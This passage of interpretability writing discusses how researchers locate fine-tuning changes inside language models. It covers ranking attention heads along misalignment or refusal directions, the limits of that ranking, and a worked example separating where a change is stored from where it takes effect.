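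One reply is that researchers can find out by using the direction to rank components by contribution. Haseeb and Tahir first looked for a layer where the gap between the models along their misalignment direction was large and consistent, and then ranked heads by that direction. They stress that the direction can be traced at this layer, but that misalignment doesn't necessarily begin there.

Son and colleagues likewise used the common refusal direction as a single scale for comparing heads in different layers. The top heads were in late layers in two models but more spread out in Gemma, so similar refusal signals can come from different places.

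The reply works only for differences in what components write, because ranking them by contribution misses changes in how they read. The ranking can also miss a component that triggers the shift but writes little of it, like the head Frank found in Qwen3-8B.

The location of a change can also mean several things. Sun and colleagues distinguish the place where a model stores a change from the place where the change starts to affect the output. Suppose fine-tuning alters one neuron in layer 5. The neuron causes an unaltered head in layer 15 to write strongly along the refusal direction, though the neuron itself writes nothing along it. An unaltered MLP in layer 25 then turns the head's signal into a refusal. Patching weights would identify the neuron, and ranking contributions would identify the head. Removing the signal just before layer 25 would stop the refusal but identify neither the neuron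 nor the head.

By contrast, an engineer can use the list of 17 heads to decide where to intervene, but can't learn from it what the heads write or why that makes the advice safer. To find that out, a researcher would have to compare the heads' outputs in the two models, and would naturally describe the differences as directions.
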